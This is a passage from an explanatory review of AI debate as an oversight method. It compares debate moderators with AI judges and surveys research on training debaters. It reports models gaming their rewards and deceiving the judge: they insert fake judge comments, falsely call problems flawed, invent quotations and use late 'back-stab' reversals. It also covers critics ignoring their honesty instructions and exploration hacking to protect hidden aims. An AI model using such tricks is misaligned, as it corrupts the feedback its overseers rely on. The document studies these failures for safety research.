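Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in a mixed jury, whose seven judges came from several model families and had different personas. With seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. This fits the theory that a jury needs members with different weaknesses. But the researchers varied the models and personas together, so they cannot tell which helped, and they did not test voting in mixed juries.

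### Debaters far more capable than the judge

These experiments leave open whether people could judge AI systems much more capable than themselves. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in ability, did not benefit from debate, and the small models were too weak to weigh the arguments. People did benefit, though they presumably knew far less about these subjects than Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call this interpretation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap and because people differ from small models in more than ability.

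There are good reasons to doubt that the human gains would continue as debaters improve. Carro and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger and more capable Claude models were also more persuasive, and none of the debaters in the three studies had been trained to beat a human judge. In the detective-story study, Liu and colleagues used AI judges to pick out effective tricks, which then moved human verdicts in the same direction. A capable debater might similarly find its judge's weaknesses with little effort by rehearsing on a model of the judge, then use only the tricks that work.

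However, none of the three studies tested debates that narrow to one small claim. Participants read a fixed number of speeches and weighed everything at once. They could not look up a disputed fact, such as whether Concorde ever carried passengers. A judge who could check that one fact would need far less knowledge of aviation to reach the right verdict, provided that she made no systematic error about it.

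## Should the person presiding correct false claims, as some human moderators do?

A moderator's corrections can make viewers' beliefs more accurate, but the judge in an AI debate is badly placed to correct the debaters. She usually knows less about the subject than a well-prepared moderator and also has to give the verdict. A separate checker is better suited to correcting false claims the opponent misses, and can leave the verdict to the judge.

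### Should the opponent go first?

Jim Lehrer and Bob Schieffer had moderated 15 American presidential debates between them by 2016. In CNN's *Jim Lehrer, Bob Schieffer* (2016), Schieffer calls the candidates the chief fact-checkers and says the moderator should first give them a chance to correct each other's false claims. Lehrer gives the example of a television interviewer who did not challenge Donald Trump's false claim to have opposed the Iraq War from the beginning. In a debate, Lehrer says, the moderator would only have had to turn to Hillary Clinton, and she would have called Trump a liar. The interview had the same weakness as consultancy, since nobody present had a reason to object.

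In advice quoted by Adweek, Schieffer says the moderator must set the record straight if the opponent stays silent. He says the moderator should wait for the opponent first because this lets viewers see how much each candidate knows. Chris Wallace of Fox News took a stricter view and said it was not his job to be a "truth squad".

The main argument for moderators correcting false claims is that opponents sometimes fail to do so. In June 2024, CNN's moderators corrected neither Trump nor Joe Biden. According to ABC News' *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate*, a CNN reporter counted at least 30 false claims by Trump and nine by Biden, but the network did not broadcast his report until more than an hour after the debate ended. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, argues in an article for Poynter (2024) that many viewers are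 only starting to follow the campaign and can't recognise falsehoods without help. Haber, Singh and colleagues (2021) add that the public is likely to remember false claims from presidential debates.

Holan also wants moderators to help the candidates check each other. She praises Kristen Welker, who moderated the last debate of 2020, for repeatedly inviting quick replies and adding only two short corrections. Holan and Schieffer therefore agree on more than the public argument suggests, since both want the opponent to respond and the moderator to be ready to correct. Wallace rejected that role for the moderator.

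### Three debates

In a 2012 presidential debate, Mitt Romney said that Barack Obama had taken 14 days to call the attack on the American mission in Benghazi, Libya, an act of terror. The moderator, Candy Crowley of CNN, told Romney that Obama had called it that sooner. Obama asked her to repeat it more loudly. Crowley then added that Romney was right about a related point, that the idea of a riot being behind the attack had taken about two weeks to come out.

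Obama had used the words in a speech, but people still disagree about whether he meant Benghazi or terrorism in general. Brand and Cianciolo (2016), in *What Most Moderators Do Wrong During Presidential Debates*, call the correction questionable and report that Crowley conceded Romney was "right in the main". Holan complains that the exchange was about a detail of wording and drew attention away from policy in Libya. Obama was able to use the moderator's authority against Romney before anyone had settled what the words meant.

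ABC chose to correct candidates when Trump debated Kamala Harris in September 2024. Linsey Davis, one of the two moderators, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Linsey Davis held Trump's feet to the fire* (2024) that people had objected to CNN letting false statements "hang". When Trump spoke of "executing" babies after birth, she replied that no state allows killing a baby after it is born. Bauder (2024) counts four corrections of Trump and none of Harris in *CBS News says it will be up to Vance and Walz*. PolitiFact's *Fact checking ABC debate whistleblower affidavit* counts five, including clarifications. Trump's supporters called the corrections unfair, and Harris's supporters welcomed them.

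Correcting one candidate more often than the other does not by itself prove bias. If a moderator had picked four of the 39 false claims in CNN's June debate at random, all four would have been Trump's about a third of the time. This calculation assumes the CNN reporter's count is correct, and it cannot show how ABC's moderators chose what to correct. But it shows why a moderator who makes only a few corrections will have trouble looking fair.

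CBS left corrections to the candidates when JD Vance debated Tim Walz three weeks later, but its moderators still intervened. After Vance talked about illegal immigrants overwhelming Springfield, Ohio, Margaret Brennan said that the Haitians who had moved there were in the country legally. Vance objected that she was fact-checking him and began to explain his point. Brennan tried to move on, they talked over each other, and CBS cut both candidates' microphones, as ABC News' *Fact-check fight* describes.

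Later in the debate, the opponent did object. Vance said that under Minnesota law a doctor has no obligation to give life-saving care to a baby that survives an abortion, and Walz, the state's governor, said that this reading of the law was untrue. CBS went to a commercial without clarifying what the law says, so viewers had to decide which man to believe. A verified quotation, like those in the reading experiments, would have given them something to check. CBS did have around 20 journalists checking claims on its website, according to TVBEurope, and it displayed a code that took viewers there, but other channels carrying the debate did not show the code.

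### What voters say they want

Shortly before the first debate of 2016, Monmouth University (2016) asked 802 registered voters whether moderators should fact-check a candidate who says something false or leave it to the opponent. Sixty percent wanted the moderators to do it, and 31% preferred to leave it to the candidates. Support for fact-checking by moderators was 69% among Clinton's voters and 46% among Trump's.

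The poll measures preference rather than accuracy. Its question also assumes that the candidate's information is false, so it leaves out the risk that the moderator is mistaken. Boston University's *Moderators should point out factual errors in real time, Americans say* (2024) reports that 69% of 1,005 adults agreed with the statement in its title. This survey did not include correction by the opponent as an option, so the higher figure does not show that support has grown.

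### What a correction changes

Corrections can change what viewers believe without changing whom they support. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments run during the 2016 campaign. In the first, people read a news article about the convention speech in which Trump described rising crime. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long decline in crime. Others also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the statistics, sometimes adding that nobody could trust the FBI.

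The researchers then asked how crime had changed, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher numbers meant a greater increase. These are the averages for Trump supporters in one of the two samples.

| Version of the article | Average belief about crime |
|---|---|
| Trump's claims only | 4.17 |
| With the FBI statistics | 3.31 |
| With the statistics and a denial | 3.62 |
| With the statistics, a denial and an attack on the FBI | 3.65 |

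The denial seems to have weakened the correction but not cancelled it, and the second sample showed the same pattern. None of the versions significantly changed how much people liked Trump.

In the second experiment, researchers asked participants to watch the first presidential debate. Straight after it, participants read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether unemployment had risen. The correction lowered the average rating by 0.54 points among Trump supporters and 0.34 among Clinton supporters. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read the correction were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but they were as likely as before to vote for him.

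Both experiments tested only corrections of Trump, and those corrections were written, so the results do not show how viewers react when a moderator interrupts. Nyhan and colleagues note that such fact-checks often correct what listeners might infer rather than what the candidate literally said. For example, a fall in a state's unemployment does not disprove a claim that factories are leaving the state.

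The change in belief is the more relevant result for AI debate, because the judge only has to decide which answer is right. A voter can accept that a claim is false and still prefer the candidate's policies. However, the voters' loyalty suggests that people will not automatically follow the rule that a debater caught in a lie loses.

In *Debating the Truth* (2017), Wintersieck found that fact-checks could affect voting intentions too. She showed 321 people an edited debate from New Jersey's 2013 election for governor, in most cases with a fact-check in a banner at the bottom of the screen. People rated a candidate's performance higher when the banner confirmed a statement and lower when it contradicted one. A rating of "half true" had no more effect than no fact-check. It made no difference whether the banner named Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact as its source.

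The election may explain why her results differ from the 2016 ones. Nyhan and colleagues point out that her participants were students and the contest was in a single state, and they suggest that fact-checks may matter more when voters know less about the candidates. Her experiment also had at least ten groups, averaging no more than about 32 people each. It measured ratings and voting intentions, so it does not show whether the banners corrected anyone's beliefs.

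Corrections can damage trust in whoever makes them. In the crime experiment, Trump supporters rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 2.7 out of 4 after reading the fact-check, compared with 3.0 without it, even though the statistics had changed their beliefs. PsyPost describes a study in which people trusted journalists less for correcting a claim than for confirming one.

Refusing to say who is right also has a drawback. Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, compared articles that only reported both sides of a dispute with articles in which the reporter also said which side was right. People who read the second kind had more accurate beliefs and thought better of the reporting, but those with little interest in the subject became less confident that they could find the truth in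 politics themselves.

### Does it matter who makes the correction?

None of these experiments had a moderator correct a claim for one audience and the opponent make the same correction for another. Research on corrections outside debates offers mixed hints. Wang and Feldman (2025), in *Source Matters?*, tested corrections attached to false information on Twitter. Most people paid little attention to a correction's source, yet corrections from the other political side were less persuasive, especially to Democrats. Corrections from people's own side worked no better than usual.

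The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes research suggesting that a rebuttal may work when it comes from a politician speaking against their own interest. An opposing debater's corrections don't meet that condition, because each one helps them win. A moderator has no stake in who wins, although supporters of the corrected candidate may suspect otherwise.

### How a judge differs from a moderator

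The jobs of moderator and AI-debate judge differ in several ways, and the experiments allow only an indirect comparison. The election experiments measure viewers' beliefs and ratings, the AI experiments count correct verdicts, and none tests both roles on the same claims.

| | Election moderator | AI-debate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Studies claims the candidates have made before | May never have met the subject |
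| Research staff | Producers and sometimes a fact-checking team | Usually none, though software may verify quotations |
| Time to react | Seconds | As long as the developer will pay for |
| Questions | Can question both candidates | Can question the debaters in some experiments |
| Verdict | None | Decides who wins |
| A wrong correction | Misleads viewers, who still decide for themselves | Can hand the win to the wrong side |
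| Silence | Viewers may take it for approval | Some rules treat an unchallenged claim as true |

The moderator's main advantage over the judge of an AI debate is preparation. Davis and her colleague David Muir watched hours of rallies and interviews, divided the topics between them and rehearsed possible answers with producers. Davis expected the abortion claim because, as she told the Los Angeles Times, "Politicians tend to say the same things again and again." An AI debater can invent an argument that nobody has seen before, so the judge cannot prepare a reply weeks ahead.

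The judge of an AI debate has more time than a moderator, however. Correcting all 39 false claims in the CNN debate, at 20 seconds each, would have taken 13 minutes, not counting the candidates' replies. A moderator also has to keep order. In *Mute buttons and more* (Jacobson, 2020), Wallace recalls his producer telling him through an earpiece to stop Trump interrupting, and Susan Page, who moderated that year's vice-presidential debate, recalls hearing that one candidate had spoken for too long. An AI debate can stop while someone checks a claim. Many viewers never see the fact-checks published on a website, but a developer can make sure that the judge reads them before she rules.

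Questions let a moderator test a claim without declaring it false. In 1976, President Gerald Ford said there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and the journalist Max Frankel repeated the statement back to him in apparent disbelief. Poynter (2020) suggests this was probably more effective than a fact-check. It was also safer, because a moderator who is mistaken does less damage by asking a question than by issuing a correction. A judge in an AI debate could ask similar questions, although Khan and colleagues found that questions did not make human judges more accurate.

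The strongest reason for a judge not to correct false claims during a debate is that she also gives the verdict. In the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Should moderators fact-check the presidential debates?*, CV Vitolo and Jordan Foley, who coach university debaters, say that when they judge contests, they let debaters make mistakes and exploit each other's without intervening. They want presidential debate moderators to intervene more because voters give the verdict and need the information. An AI-debate judge is closer to the contest judge. If she announces halfway through that a claim is false, she has already ruled on part of the case, and both debaters can adapt their remaining arguments to what she believes.

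A separate checker could correct false claims without deciding the debate, but the judge might take its silence on other claims as approval. Viewers learn nothing from the silence of a moderator who never corrects anyone, but once a moderator has corrected four claims out of 39, they may assume that the other 35 are true. A checker in an AI debate could avoid this problem by listing the claims it has examined.

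The checker can be wrong too, as Crowley may have been, so the debater it corrects should be able to answer. Vance had only a moment to reply before CBS cut the microphones. In an AI debate, the checker could cite its evidence, both debaters could respond, and the judge would treat the correction as another claim to verify.

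## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's verdict?

Training a model to win a judge's approval can make a good judge unreliable without changing the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 99% of wrong answers that call the problem flawed, and 10% of other wrong answers. Before training, a model might wrongly call the problem flawed once in 100 questions, so the weakness would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. In training, the model would earn an average reward of 0.90 by solving every problem and 0.99 by always calling the problem flawed, so training favours the false claim. Once the model always makes that claim, the judge is wrong 99% of the time, although its verdict on any given answer is the same as before.

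*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies this kind of exploitation in judges that have no reference answer. It also appears without training, when a model writes several programs or solutions to competition problems and the judge chooses among them. Zhou limits the gap between the judge's scores and the answers' true accuracy to at most 1 minus that accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points by fooling the judge, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50.

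The critic that Elasky and colleagues tested, like most critics so far, had never trained against its judge, so it had not learned what misleads the judge. A developer who uses the judge's verdicts as rewards also needs to know how the model answers after thousands of rounds of training.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

The first attempts used the reading-comprehension questions described earlier, with a judge who could not see the story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a version of Claude 2 to argue for both answers. Earlier models at Anthropic had often failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Each debater's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer.

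The judge trained alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The improvement seems to come from the judge's training, because stronger debaters did not make the same judge clearly more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, and the debaters were much smaller Llama 3 models. Training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge made the consultant more persuasive but did not change the judge's accuracy.

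After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant became repetitive, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tried GPT-4o as the judge. Its preferences among versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

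This suggests that an opponent discourages judge hacking, although not necessarily by exposing false claims, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply. Both studies assigned one side to defend the wrong answer, so they could measure the judge's accuracy but not whether training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

### DeepMind's experiment on mathematics

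*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the experiment whose rewards were used as an example at the start. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The experiment uses math problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, and each problem has a known final answer.

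The model being trained, which is in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. The judge solves about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained starts slightly below this level but soon passes it, so the weaker model is then supervising the stronger one.

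| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Alice's solution | Alice receives *r*, the share of eight votes in her favour |
| Solution and critique | The solution, then Bob's critique | Alice receives *r*, Bob 1 − *r* |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | The same, then Alice's reply | Alice receives *r* for both of her turns, Bob 1 − *r* |
| Direct check | Nothing, because a program compares the final answer with the answer key | Alice receives 1 or 0 |

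Only the direct check uses the answer key for training. It shows roughly how much the model could improve with a perfect judge. The other arrangements use the key only to measure the results.

Alice and Bob can each reason privately before writing the text that the judge sees. Bob's critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses reward in proportion to any excess. The judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is right, even if her reasoning is poor.

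### Measuring the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the sign that a model is hacking the judge. The MCC compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

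A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. In a hypothetical example, Alice answers 100 problems and gets 70 right, both before and after she learns to fool the judge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 6 | 27 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 87% | 72% |
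| Judge's MCC | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Alice's reward has risen by 27 points, although she gives no more right answers than before. The judge's verdicts are 72% accurate, but accepting every answer would have achieved 70%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) better reflects how weakly the verdicts now track which answers are right. It also falls when Bob persuades the judge to reject right answers.

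### Training with and without a critic

When the judge read only the solution, Alice's accuracy rose and then declined, while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. About 90% of her solutions contained such fake comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

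Such tricks carry over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. With direct checking, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the gap was smaller with the AI judge. They suggest that a judge's blind spots are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn to fool the judge on a few problems where that is easy, and then fool it on others too.

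With Bob's critique, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling, and the peak was slightly higher.

| Arrangement | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solution only | 72.6% |
| Solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Direct check | 77.3% |

The researchers describe the improvement as a share of the gap between the solution-only result and the direct check. With one more decimal place, it is

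(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This share of the gap sounds larger than the gain it describes, which is two more right answers in every 100. It also depends heavily on the result for direct checking, which comes from a single run. If the true figure for direct checking were 75.9%, at the lower end of the margin of error, the same two points would make up about 65% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but admit that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. Attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together.

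The comparison of peaks also leaves out the critic's main benefit, which is that debate makes the choice of stopping point matter much less. To stop the solution-only training at 72.6%, a developer would need to know when accuracy had peaked, which requires the answer key. Without it, the developer sees only a rising reward and would probably train the model well past its best point.

Debate training is slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two players' training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions.

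To check whether the players kept improving, they also had versions of Alice compete against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved over roughly the first 40% of training and Bob over the first quarter, after which neither clearly improved. The results showed no obvious sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. However, the competing versions were only 5% of training apart, so this test could miss a slower cycle.

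### The reward overrode the critic's instructions

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for Bob. Under the "Honest Broker" instructions, his first duty was to the truth. He had to explain the one error that changed the answer or, if he found none, confirm that the solution was correct. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" instructions, he had to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If he found no mistake, he had to tell the judge which part most needed checking, without saying that the solution was correct.

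After training, Bob behaved the same way under both setups. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did, even when his instructions required it. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He occasionally won a vote with these quibbles, but seldom a majority.

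The debaters stopped following the instructions to be fair once they were rewarded for winning. In a separate test, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the answer key to reward Bob for accuracy. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly.

So Bob could learn to recognise wrong answers more easily than he could convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts are too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge sticks to its first opinion. Persuasion is also difficult because a faulty solution can still end in the right number, so even after Bob proves that a step is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

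### A weaker judge needs the rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested how much depends on the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, the judge could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote.

Alice took longer to fool the weakened judge when it read Bob's critique as well as her solution, and longer still when it also read her rebuttal. Training with all three turns and the weakened judge left Alice almost as accurate as training with only the solution and critique and the normal judge. Preliminary tests found that adding the rebuttal had no benefit for the normal judge.

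The debates themselves were less reassuring. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. His valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. When Alice could reply, she also used bold type and capitals and made accusations against Bob, yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without her reply. Reading an answer to Bob's bluffs may have helped, but the researchers do not know why the verdicts improved.

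A program that checks quotations, like the one used in the reading experiments, could catch the ones Bob invented, but Kenton and colleagues did not test this.

### What happened without a word limit

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments. His critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem. In a post about the experiment, the team adds that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

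For example, if Bob wins half the votes against Alice's right solutions and nearly all the votes against her wrong ones, training strongly rewards her for being right. But if he wins all eight votes whatever she writes, right and wrong solutions both earn 0. Training then no longer favors right solutions, and Alice can lose skills she had already learned.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

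A word limit is crude because it also restricts honest critiques. Bob can point out a wrong sign in one sentence, but he may need more than 150 words to explain why a long argument misses a case. If he cannot fit that objection into his critique, Alice has no reason to avoid the error. The limit would probably do more harm in open-ended research than on competition problems with short solutions.

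When the researchers made Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions also led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

### A second experiment with deceptive critics

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained debaters in a similar way, and the judge became much less reliable (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026). One model proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, a copy of the model criticises it, and a judge decides whether to accept the solution. In the longer version, the proposer replies and the critic makes a final statement.

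The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With a weak judge, the debate results fell between those of a consultant with no opponent and those of direct checking, as the researchers had hoped. In the longer version, however, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. They might call a correct solution incomplete and say it did not meet the standard of a proof. In the longer debates, they also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab". The critic first agrees that the solution appears correct, then declares it incorrect in the final statement, when the proposer can no longer answer.

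The proposer kept improving under a judge that rejected right answers, probably because Wells and colleagues scored each solution against the average of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of the eight are right, and the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125, so right solutions average 0.075 above it and wrong ones 0.075 below. Training therefore still favours right solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them, until the critic wins every time.

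### Why the two experiments differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Problems | Unpublished competition problems, with room to improve | The harder part of a public collection, MATH |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 500 to 600 words |
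| Who speaks last | The critic, or Alice when she has a rebuttal | The critic |
| Training runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One for each arrangement |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer with a critic | Falls as critics learn to deceive it |

Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the difference. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions, and they believe this is why the other team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems also give a critic few chances to win honestly. If the proposer is right nine times in ten, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most one debate in ten, and it has to deceive the judge to win more.

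Length probably matters as well. The critics in the second experiment could write several times as much as Bob, and Bob also came to dominate the judge when there was no word limit. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Neither team varied the problems, the judge and the length of critiques separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, not for being honest, and it speaks last. They suggest either heavily penalizing any critique that the proposer can show to be spurious or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's two-turn debates and the judge stayed reliable.

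The second experiment is also much smaller and had only one run of each arrangement. The instructions for debate were refined more carefully than those for the consultant, and the paper makes no claims about which method is better. The deceptive critics appeared with both judges, though more slowly with the stronger one.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

DeepMind's team argues in the post that a dishonest Bob can be acceptable because they keep only Alice's first answer once training is over. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the best case he can, whether or not it is true. Bob has done his job if Alice has learned to write solutions that survive such attacks. Wells and colleagues likewise say that a protocol with dishonest critics might be acceptable if only the quality of the proposals matters.

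This is a reasonable defence as long as Bob's lies fail more often against right answers than against wrong ones. Otherwise he weakens the signal that Alice learns from. The defence also assumes that Bob's habit of lying doesn't spread beyond his role. In DeepMind's experiment, the same model plays Alice and Bob, and training against the weakened judge rewarded it for inventing quotations. The team worries that behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others, which is its main reason for wanting accurate rewards. It did not test whether Bob's bluffing affects what the model does outside debates.

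A critic that never trains might avoid the problem, since it can't learn which lies work. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, an ordinary critic helped about as much as one selected for its most damaging critiques. But in preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an unchanging critic was no better than none. They conclude that Bob, the critic, has to train alongside Alice.

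These findings may be compatible. Choosing among existing solutions cannot produce a trick that the model would never have tried, or transfer a trick from one problem to the next. Training can do both, so Alice may learn to get past a critic that never adapts. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges these differences and plans to compare its method with full training. The question remains open because DeepMind gives few details of its test.

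### What a safety case would require

A developer who wanted to rely on debate for a powerful AI system would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines one with four main claims. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

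1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When both play these strategies, the system's answers are nearly always correct.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose sabotage takes at least ten, and the agent performs 500 actions before the company resets it. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the agent has about a 3% chance of reaching ten. If each has a 0.2% chance, the agent's chance of reaching ten is about one in ten million. A hostile agent would not make errors independently, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible.

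A model is expected to stand in for human judges. Random mistakes by either are acceptable, but systematic ones must be rare. The developer has to show that they are rare for both the people and the model that imitates them, and nobody yet knows how rare they need to be.

In the training experiments, judges that gave useful verdicts at first had weaknesses that Alice or Bob could find within a single training run. Testing a judge on sample debates beforehand, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, would not reveal a weakness that appears only after a debater has learned to exploit it. A developer would also have to test the judge on debates from trained debaters, and repeat the test as the debaters improve.

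The opponent has to meet demanding conditions too. Buhl and colleagues want a game in which both debaters are honest when they play their best strategies, but Bob and the critics in the second experiment became less honest as they learned. DeepMind's answer is that only Alice has to be honest. That would weaken the condition, and a safety case would then need a separate argument that debate still leads to correct answers when the critic is dishonest.

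Results were stable after 40% of DeepMind's training, which suggests that the players had largely stopped changing their strategies and supports part of the first claim. But larger changes might still have improved those strategies, even if small ones did not. The players' accuracy also levelled off below that of the model trained by direct checking, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why.

The first claim also fails if a debater deliberately avoids a higher-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. An AI system might do this, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, to protect a hidden aim. They admit that they have no reliable way to rule it out. One test they propose is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls. The test needs a robust judge, because if Bob can hack the judge, Alice's reward could fall even if she had held nothing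 back.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training made her ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. In a further test with the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to mislead the judge. He kept inventing errors throughout training, yet Alice still improved. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model told to answer wrongly has no aim of its own to protect. In their post, they warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate training has to begin before models become misaligned.

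The safety case also depends on other conditions that remain untested. It needs rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, and its conclusions must hold up despite small errors in the supporting claims. The DeepMind experiment says little about either condition, because Bob had a single short turn and the debate never narrowed to one disputed step. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for this purpose, but Guan and Hou could not get it to work with a very small model. The sketch also concerns AI research, where a false result can take weeks to discover and there is usually no answer key for checking whether the judge is still reliable.
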